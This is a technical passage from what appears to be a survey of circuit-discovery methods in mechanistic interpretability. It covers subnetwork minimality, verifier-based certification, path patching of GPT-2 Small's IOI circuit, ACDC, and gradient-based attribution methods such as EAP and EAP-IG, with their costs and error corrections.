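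Adolfi and colleagues think common search methods are solving this easier problem. Their example is the greedy search that Conmy and colleagues proposed, which is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks. These can resemble the smallest subnetworks in useful ways. On this account, the search can return interesting subnetworks that still contain many unnecessary parts, and its performance can vary widely between tasks. Adolfi and colleagues add that binary search could reduce the number of forward passes from n to log2 n and keep the guarantee.

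The argument does more to explain why needless parts remain than why greedy search succeeds. A full network with at least one essential part is already quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality cannot explain why a greedy search discards most of a network. In an experiment by Hadad and colleagues, binary search finished sooner than the greedy pass but stopped at larger subnetworks.

### When a single pass is enough

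Even the exhaustive search can return a subnetwork far larger than the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x for x between 0 and 1, with one hidden node for each of the three terms. Removing any one node changes the output, so both the greedy and the exhaustive search keep everything, even though removing the first two nodes together would leave x, the correct output. With 1,000 such cancelling pairs, the searches would keep all 2,002 nodes, including the output node, when two are enough. Exact cancellation is contrived, but trained networks do contain parts that have opposing effects, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name.

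The trap disappears if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful subnetwork never makes it unfaithful. The test is not monotonic on the XOR network, where {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not. With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal subnetwork. To see why, suppose the final subnetwork contained a smaller faithful one, S, and pick a part of the final subnetwork that is not in S. When the pass tested this part, all of S was still present, so by monotonicity the network without the part was faithful, and the pass would have removed it.

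Tests that give each ablated part one fixed value are not monotonic in general. Hadad and colleagues construct a monotonic test by letting the ablated parts take any values they could have on inputs from a chosen region. The subnetwork passes only if it agrees with the full network in the worst case. The allowed values include the ones the parts would have had without ablation, so putting a part back can remove cases of disagreement but cannot add any.

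The proof requires that the region supplying the stand-in values contain the region of inputs under test, and that any combination of values from different inputs in it also be allowed. The second condition is demanding because a single input determines all the activations together in a real network, so a mixture of values from two inputs may be one that no input produces.

### Approaching the smallest subnetwork

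A subset-minimal subnetwork can still be larger than the smallest one. Suppose a network has parts A, B, C and D, and a subnetwork is faithful if it contains A or contains both B and C. This test is monotonic. If a greedy pass tests A first, it removes A because B and C are enough. It then keeps B and C and removes D. The result, {B, C}, is subset-minimal, but {A} is also faithful and is smaller.

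Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest faithful subnetwork using blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal makes the full network unfaithful. If the test is monotonic, every faithful subnetwork contains at least one part from every blocking set. Conversely, any group that contains a part from every blocking set is faithful, since otherwise the parts outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful subnetwork is therefore the smallest group that contains a part from every blocking set, which is called a minimum hitting set.

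In the example, removing any single part leaves the network faithful. Of the six pairs, only {A, B} and {A, C} are blocking sets. The smallest group that shares a part with both is {A}. A final check confirms that A alone is faithful, so it is the smallest faithful subnetwork.

On a larger network, the search tests single parts, then pairs, then triples, and after each round computes a minimum hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. If this hitting set is faithful, it is a smallest subnetwork. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest subnetwork, because finding more blocking sets cannot make the minimum hitting set smaller. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but specialised solvers can often do it, and the number of groups to test is the more serious obstacle.

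Hadad and colleagues ran this search on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using 50 images and testing groups of at most three neurons. The network's layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, so there are up to 6,579 groups to test for each image, compared with trillions for the edges of GPT-2 Small. In some runs, the greedy pass found a subnetwork whose size matched the lower bound, so no smaller one would pass the test. In others, the hitting set passed the test. These conclusions depend on monotonicity. In each run, all the stand-in values came from a single input, so the theorem applies only if the network meets the condition on combinations.

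### Proving agreement over a region

A subnetwork can match the full network on a sample but differ from it on an almost identical input. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.55), with one neuron for each term, and the sample contains only x = 0.5. The second neuron outputs 0 there, so a subnetwork without it matches the full network exactly. At x = 0.6, the full network outputs 0.65 and the subnetwork outputs 0.6.

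A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about every input in a region. In this example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − 0.55 lies between −0.15 and 0.05, and the second neuron outputs between 0 and 0.05. The subnetwork is therefore never wrong by more than 0.05. Verifiers compute such bounds layer by layer. When the bounds are too loose to decide whether a statement is true, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a particular neuron is active and one where it is inactive. The number of cases can double with each neuron it splits, and exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple neurons like these. A greedy search with a verifier still makes only n checks, but a single check may take exponential time.

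Checking faithfulness requires comparing two networks, but a verifier analyses only one, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network with a copy in which every part outside the subnetwork has a fixed value, such as zero. Both halves of this larger network receive the same input. The verifier then has to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

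A variation tests changes to the stand-in values instead. The subnetwork runs on the original sample while the full network runs on a nearby input, and the ablated parts copy their values from the full network. The verifier must prove that, for every nearby input, the subnetwork's output stays close to the full network's output on the original sample. Hadad and colleagues stack three networks to test both kinds of change at once, as in the search for blocking sets.

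### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues compared sampling and certification on four networks, trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The first three networks classify images, while the TaxiNet network estimates a number used to control a taxiing aircraft. To find each subnetwork, they took three images, all of the same class for the classification networks, and made one greedy pass with zero ablation. One version of the search checked only the three images, while the other had to prove agreement on every image in a small region around each. They then used the verifier to measure what share of the subnetworks were robust, meaning faithful throughout these regions.

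| Network | Parts | Time, sampling | Time, certified | Average size, sampling | Average size, certified | Robust, sampling | Robust, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% |

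The 100% is true by construction, since the certified search removes a part only when the verifier has proved that the rest remains faithful. The more informative result is that most of the subnetworks found by sampling failed, even though the regions were tiny. For CIFAR-10, no pixel value could change by more than 0.015, which is almost invisible. Certification usually added only a few parts. Compared with the sampled subnetworks on MNIST, the certified ones had on average 4.1 additional neurons and were missing 0.8.

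How poorly sampling performs depends on how agreement is defined. The MNIST figures in the table require the logit of the correct digit to stay within 2.0 of its value in the full network. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled subnetworks passed. Under this looser rule, however, the certified subnetworks were more than twice as large, averaging 12.0 neurons against 5.2.

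Larger regions also take more computation. When MNIST pixels could change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled subnetworks passed. The certified search took 1,700 seconds and kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, which leaves little of the simplification that makes a subnetwork useful. Some of these neurons may be unnecessary, because the verifier had at most 45 seconds for splitting cases in each check, and the search must keep a neuron when the proof doesn't finish in time.

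Tests of the stand-in values gave similar results. Between 33% and 63% of the subnetworks found with ordinary zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the network and the method. The certified versions took 176 to 5,409 seconds. On CIFAR-10, all three methods kept at least 64 of the 72 filters on average, so the certificate there applies to nearly the whole network.

### What limits larger networks

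The certified search on CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds for each of its 72 checks. At that rate, one pass over the edges of GPT-2 Small would take about 15 days, but current verifiers can't complete even one check on a model of this kind. Verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

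Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so simple bounds on each can give very loose bounds on the product. Transformers also divide the residual stream by a quantity that depends on the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that complete verifiers, which can in principle prove or disprove any property they are given, scale poorly to attention layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with language models of up to about two billion parameters, but had to compute their bounds one layer at a time, without carrying the set of possible inputs through the whole model.

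Another approach is to change the model so that a verifier can check it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) started with a model the size of GPT-2 Small whose attention and neurons use functions that are easier to verify. Somani then removed the rescaling and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that decide where to attend from the tokens and their positions. In the resulting model, a subnetwork with three edges chose the correct closing quotation mark, single or double, on all 1,280 test prompts. Removing any one edge changed the answer on 640 prompts, so the subnetwork is locally minimal, though Somani does not claim it is the smallest. All the proofs together took 67 seconds.

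These proofs apply to the rebuilt model and the 1,280 prompts, not to an ordinary language model. The method also found no small subnetwork for a very similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, where only a subnetwork with all 144 attention heads matched exactly.

A different kind of certificate already works on unmodified GPT-2 Small, because it doesn't require a verifier. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the example inputs and keep only the parts that a large majority of the runs select. For the IOI task, they guarantee with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing up to nine examples would not change the selected edges. The resulting subnetwork had 12.9% of the edges, while the one from the original search had 30%, and both subnetworks answered every test prompt correctly.

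Repeating the search adds little time, because the program can score each example once and reuse the scores. On an image classifier, all 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run. The certificate covers only which parts the search selects, so checking whether those parts reproduce the model's behaviour still requires ordinary tests on sample inputs.

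## Testing one connection at a time

The most direct way to search an ordinary language model is to disturb one connection, measure how much the output changes, and move on to the next connection. The method needs only sample inputs and forward passes. Researchers first did this by hand, most famously to find the subnetwork for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, and later automated it.

### Patching a node, an edge or a path

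In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the original input and on the contrasting input, and saves the activations from both runs. The researcher then runs the model on the original input again, but replaces one node's output with its value from the contrasting run and lets the later layers recompute. Mueller and colleagues call the resulting change in the measurement the node's indirect effect. The saved activations can be reused, so each further node takes only one forward pass per input.

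Overwriting a node changes what every later part receives from it. To test a single edge, the researcher sends the stand-in value to one receiver and the original value to all the others.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to separate a head's direct effect on a receiver from effects that pass through other heads. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the activations.
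2. Do the same with the contrasting sentence, which for IOI contains three different names.
3. Run the original sentence again, replacing the chosen head's output with its value from step 2 and holding every other attention head at its value from step 1. Record what the receiver computes.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

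In the third run, the other heads cannot pass on the change, so it reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, count four forward passes per edge, although the first two runs can be reused for every edge.

Researchers usually start at the output and work backwards. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. The researchers first patched direct connections to the output and identified the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head. They then patched connections into the MLP block in layer 11, followed by those in layers 10, 9 and 8, and found the attention heads that pick up the "17".

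### The IOI subnetwork

Wang and colleagues worked backwards in the same way and arrived at a subnetwork of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. They sorted the heads into seven kinds. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", these do the following:

| Kind of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | records that the preceding word was "John" |
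| Duplicate token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | second "John" | uses the record at "went" to locate the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | "to" | reads this information and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | "to" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
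| Backup name mover | "to" | takes over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The search began with direct connections to the output. Patching three heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others, the negative name movers, raised it. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers instead lowered that name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which limits the penalty for wrong answers during training.

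Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and found the four S-Inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They then patched the earlier duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the information about where the repeated name first appeared reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping the position reduced it by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than the name itself.

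This account suggests that repeating the other name as well would cause the model to make errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

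Wang and colleagues identified the backup name movers by ablating all three name movers at once, repeating the path patching and picking the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the output. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the other four attended equally to both names or favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity.

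Leaving out the backup and negative heads barely affects faithfulness, but the smaller subnetwork is incomplete, because ablating the name movers makes it fail while the full model keeps working. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by ablating the same heads in the subnetwork and the full model and comparing the results. Their 26-head subnetwork passed when they chose the heads to ablate at random or by kind. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose ablation left a gap between the two of up to 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the model's original score.

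This took a lot of manual work. At each step backwards, Wang and colleagues patched the candidate heads, studied where the important ones attended, and designed experiments to test what those heads did. They skipped some checks for lack of time and left the role of the MLP blocks mostly unexplained. Conmy and colleagues considered this reliance on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours.

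### Automating the search

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It is a greedy pass over the edges, starting with the full graph:

1. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, go through the incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers.
3. Temporarily replace the value on one edge with its value from the contrasting input, run the model on the examples, and compare its predictions with those of the full model.
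4. Delete the edge permanently if the mismatch grows by less than a threshold, τ. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC usually measures the mismatch with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If G is the full graph, H the current subnetwork and H′ the subnetwork without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

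Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. If deleting an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the algorithm removes the edge. It then keeps the next edge if deleting that one would raise the divergence to 0.31. Each comparison is with the current subnetwork, so many small increases can add up to a large mismatch.

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence to logit difference because a search that maximises logit difference can find a subnetwork that does the task better than the full model. On IOI, such a search never found the negative name movers.

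On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. These made up only about a quarter of the 262 edges in the subnetwork that researchers had found by hand, but they covered all five kinds of parts in it. On IOI, with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, which were enough to do the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. With the threshold lowered to 0.00398, it kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

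ACDC also found a subnetwork for a behaviour that had no established one. GPT-2 Small predicts "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". The subnetwork carries information about the name through the word "is", where the MLP block in layer 7 has more incoming connections than any other node.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues tried it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the right subnetworks were known. ACDC recovered both exactly when it replaced the values of removed connections with zeros (zero ablation), but did poorly when it replaced them with values from other inputs. On another task, the order in which it visited the heads affected the result.

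### How the cost grows

The nine-head IOI run took eight minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. It used 50 sentences and a graph simplified to about 11,600 edges by not separating the query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

The number of edges grows much faster than the number of layers or heads. Doubling both gives these totals:

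| Edges into | 12 layers of 12 heads (GPT-2 Small) | 24 layers of 24 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 31,320 | 498,528 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 7,500 |
| Final output | 157 | 601 |
| Total | 32,491 | 506,629 |

The larger model has four times as many heads, and each can receive input from roughly four times as many earlier parts, so it has about 15.6 times as many connections in total.

Each forward pass also takes more computation. If the heads stay the same size, twice as many heads per layer need a residual stream twice as wide, and each layer then has about four times as many weights. With twice as many layers, a forward pass takes roughly eight times as much computation, so the whole search takes about 125 times as much. A search that takes five and a half minutes on the smaller model would take more than 11 hours on the larger one.

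*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives each token position its own nodes, which adds many edges. Conmy and colleagues left positions out of an experiment on Python code because the long inputs would have made the search much slower. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) also say that the number of edges is what limits ACDC on larger models.

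### Redundant and cooperating connections

Even a search that can afford to test every edge will miss some joint effects. Conmy and colleagues demonstrate this with the function

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Setting either input to 0 gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, so nothing changes. Setting both to 0 gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.

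A greedy search that tests a first will delete it, because the output stays the same. It must then keep b, because deleting both would bring the output down to 0. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. A method that tests each input with the other still in place finds neither. Either input alone makes a faithful subnetwork, but a researcher who concluded that b was the whole mechanism and switched it off in the full model would see no change in the output.

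Large models show similar behaviour. In early experiments on IOI, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did the task well when they ablated any single MLP block after the first, but could no longer do it when they ablated all of those blocks together.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort such cases into three types, which they call gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own amount. They built a small example of each, with these outputs:

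| Gate | Both inputs on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Most searches use noising, which starts with both inputs on and switches them off one at a time. Noising finds both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates but misses the OR gate, where switching off one input changes nothing while the other is still on. Denoising does the opposite: it starts from the run on the contrasting input and restores original values one at a time. It finds both inputs of the OR and ADDER gates but misses the AND gate, where restoring one input changes nothing while the other is still off. A greedy search keeps its earlier deletions in place, so it still finds one input of the gate it would otherwise miss.

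Chen and colleagues recommend running both procedures and adjusting them so that each keeps about the same number of edges. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. If one subnetwork is much larger than the other, the comparison will mislabel many ADDER edges. In ACDC, the combined method adds the two procedures' changes in divergence and compares the total with the threshold. This takes roughly twice as much work as one procedure, but far less than testing combinations of edges.

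Chen and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small with three tasks, including IOI. Removing the combined subnetwork damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined subnetwork contained more of the redundant parts. Repeated searches also found more similar subnetworks. For IOI subnetworks of 1,000 edges, two ACDC runs differed by about 22 fewer edges on average than with noising alone.

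The gates also fit what Wang and colleagues had found about the IOI heads. Induction heads need input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads, which makes an AND gate. S-Inhibition heads act as an OR gate because they receive interchangeable inputs from several induction heads. The final output adds up the contributions of the three name movers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined subnetworks are no more faithful than ordinary ones, so their advantage is hard to demonstrate. The three types also do not cover every possible interaction. Suppose a part is active whenever at least two of its three inputs are on. Switching off one input leaves two on, and restoring one input when all three are off leaves only one on, so neither test changes the output. Finding all three inputs would require testing pairs, which brings back the growth in combinations that single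 tests are meant to avoid.

### Scoring whole paths

A list of important edges does not show which routes information takes through them. If two important edges lead into a head and two lead out, there are four possible routes, and perhaps only two matter. Brunello and colleagues therefore score complete paths from the token embedding to the output, using a method called isolating path effects (IPE).

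To remove the path that runs from a through b and c to the output, IPE first subtracts a's contribution from b's input and recalculates b. It then passes only the resulting change in b's output to c, and the change in c's output to the final residual stream. If x is a node's ordinary input, f the function it computes and Δ the change that arrives along the path, the node passes on

f(x + Δ) − f(x)

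For example, suppose b and c both compute ReLU, b's ordinary input is 3, and 2 of that comes from a. Removing a's contribution changes b's output from 3 to 1. If c's ordinary input is 1, this lowers it to −1, and c's output falls from 1 to 0, so the path's effect on the final residual stream is −1. IPE only has to recalculate the nodes on the path, which takes less work than a full forward pass. It can also replace a's contribution with its value from a contrasting input instead of removing it.

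The difficulty is the number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP block or around it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 10^17, paths. The model with 24 layers of 24 heads has 50 options per layer and 50^24, or about 6 × 10^40, paths. It has 15.6 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small, but more than 10^23 times as many paths.

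IPE avoids testing most of these paths by building them backwards from the output. It adds one earlier node at a time and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail when contributions cancel. If two complete paths share their last few nodes and have effects of +5 and −5, the shared part may appear to have no effect, and the search will drop both.

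On IOI, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-found subnetwork but only 47.6% of its edges. Lowering the threshold finds more edges, but the computation required grows exponentially, and they consider the current version of IPE unsuitable for much larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared IPE with other methods on IOI. IPE was among the best in GPT-2 Small but far behind in Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges in Qwen-2.5 because that model has more layers and therefore many more paths to search.

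## Scoring or learning all connections at once

A search that tests edges one at a time takes at least one forward pass per edge. Gradients let a program handle all the edges at once, either by estimating each edge's effect from a few passes or by training a mask, a list of values between 0 and 1 that set how much of each edge the network keeps.

### Edge attribution patching

For each number inside the network, a gradient gives the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass, working from the output to the input, computes all these rates. It usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

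Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, uses these rates to estimate the result of activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Take an edge from node u to node v. Let z be u's output on the original input, z′ its output on the contrasting input, and g the gradient of the measurement with respect to v's input. The edge's attribution score is

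score = (z′ − z) · g

Each symbol stands for a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If u's output changes from (1, 3) to (2, 1) and g is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1. Patching this edge should therefore raise the measurement by about 0.1.

Scoring all the edges takes three passes. A forward pass on the contrasting input gives z′ for every node, a forward pass on the original input gives z, and a backward pass from the original run gives g for every node's input. A node's input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges, so all the edges into v share the same g, and all the edges out of u share the same difference between z and z′. In GPT-2 Small, 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

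Sun points out that for n examples and k parts, activation patching takes on the order of nk passes and attribution patching on the order of n. For 100 examples and the edges of GPT-2 Small, activation patching takes about 3.2 million passes and attribution patching about 300. Attribution patching also requires one dot product per edge. In CodeLlama-13B, these would take about 40 billion operations per token, which is somewhat more than a forward pass but far less than millions of passes.

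Syed and colleagues turn scores into a subnetwork by keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores. Ignoring the sign matters because some parts, such as the negative name movers, work against the right answer. The top edges may not form a connected route, so some researchers build the subnetwork greedily instead. They start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already included.

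Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found subnetworks by hand. EAP matched those subnetworks better than ACDC did on two of the tasks. This was surprising because EAP's scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects and were roughly twice as large as they should have been.

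### Where the slope misleads

The formula assumes that the output changes along a straight line as an edge's value moves from z to z′. Suppose the output is

f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

and patching moves a from 2 to 0. The output falls from 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 to 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so the true effect has size 1. But f is flat for every a above 1, which means that the gradient at 2 is 0, and so is the estimate. A search would discard an edge that decides the output.

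The estimate can also be too large. If patching moves a from 0 to 2, the slope at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true effect. Syed and colleagues found curves of this shape when they examined the worst overestimates in their documentation model.

Integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining predictions by their inputs, replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the way. Divide the route from 2 to 0 into four equal steps and take the slope at the middle of each:

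| Value of a | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average slope is 0.5 and a moves by 2, so the estimated effect has size 1, which is exactly right.

A zero gradient also prevents plain EAP from using KL divergence as its measurement. Before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is 0 and every edge gets a score of 0.

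### EAP with integrated gradients

Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in EAP-IG. Instead of moving each edge's value separately, they blend the token embeddings of the original and contrasting inputs, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. If x and x′ are the two lists of embeddings and m is the number of steps, the blends are

x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

Each blend requires one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradients for every node at once. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as long as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the model's predictions on a blend differ from those on the original input.

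Accuracy depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. The original code takes it at the end of each step. In the example above, five steps put the samples at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the estimate is 0.8. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints instead, which takes no extra computation. For smooth functions, doubling the number of steps cuts the error of the average to about a quarter with midpoints, compared with about a half with endpoints.

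Using more steps cannot make an EAP-IG score converge on the activation patching effect. Blending the inputs changes every node at once, and the activations of nodes deep in the network need not change linearly when the embeddings do. A slower variant blends the activations instead, one layer at a time. According to Mueller and colleagues, the computation it needs grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of layers. With five steps, it needs about 60 forward and backward passes per example for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and about 160 for a model with 32 layers.

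Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The gap between EAP and EAP-IG was large on subject–verb agreement. EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low, although the task depends on it, and selected many edges out of heads that had no incoming edges in the subnetwork. When the researchers removed these dead ends, EAP's subnetworks of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left, a problem that EAP-IG avoided.

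On IOI, with logit difference as the measurement, both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while subnetworks based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP lay mainly in the few dozen most important edges, which matter more to a small subnetwork than the thousands with scores near zero. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the exact patching scores, with correlations always above 0.8, but its total error was not reliably smaller than EAP's.

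### Correcting the estimates

EAP-IG is still widely used. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) uses it for the main results and uses EAP-GP, a newer variant designed to handle flat slopes better, only in a pilot. Other recent work aims to find where gradient estimates are wrong and correct them, but most of it scores single parts, such as heads or neurons, rather than edges.

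In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to the layers after the patched part, not to the part itself. They compared the curvature of the whole network's response with that of the patched neuron's own function. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates much worse.

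Their remedy is to add the next term of the approximation. If δ is the change in a part's output and H the table of second derivatives of the measurement, the estimate becomes

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For example, if the measurement is a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the ordinary estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the total to 8, the true change.

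The correction would not help with f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), because the curve at 2 has neither slope nor curvature. Splitting the move into several steps and correcting each one does help. Zhang and Wang tested both versions and measured the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
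|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow to run |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

In Pythia-410M, patching changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots. Integrated gradients here requires a separate calculation for each head, so it is much slower than EAP-IG.

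A good correction can recover important components that a ranking would otherwise miss. One previous token head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

However, the extra computation offsets much of the benefit. A single correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each head, and the five-step version takes ten backward passes. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and involves no approximation. For whole heads, the analysis of the errors is therefore more useful than the correction.

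Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use their extra computation for exact patching instead. Their method, Guided-AP, first scores every neuron in a layer by attribution patching. It then patches a small sample of neurons, chosen to cover both high and low scores, and calculates the error of each estimate. It adds the median error to the score of every neuron it has not measured. If the errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30, it adds 0.03, whereas the mean would be 0.084 because of the one large error. Guided-AP uses the remaining computation to patch the neurons with the largest scores.

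With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP took one to two seconds for each of Gemma-2-9B's 14,336-neuron layers. Its average error was 17 to 26% lower than that of checking only the largest scores for the same amount of time. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, it took four to seven seconds per layer. The advantage depends on the task and the accuracy required. Guided-AP was about eight times faster than checking the largest scores at bringing the error below 1% on IOI, but checking the largest scores was faster on subject–verb agreement.

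Accurate scores for single parts don't guarantee a faithful subnetwork. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a method that adjusts how gradients flow through attention, estimated the effects of individual heads less accurately than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM is designed to select edges that work well together rather than to estimate individual effects.

All these scores also depend on the choice of contrasting input. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores parts without one. It averages the gradients of the model's weights across several paraphrases of each example, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel out. Singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that these averages share within each layer's attention heads or MLP block. A part scores highly if it accounts for much of those shared directions. In GPT-2 Small, the ten top-ranked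 heads for IOI all belonged to the known subnetwork. The method ranks only 168 parts of that model, not its edges, and testing the ranking still required contrasting inputs.

### Information flow routes

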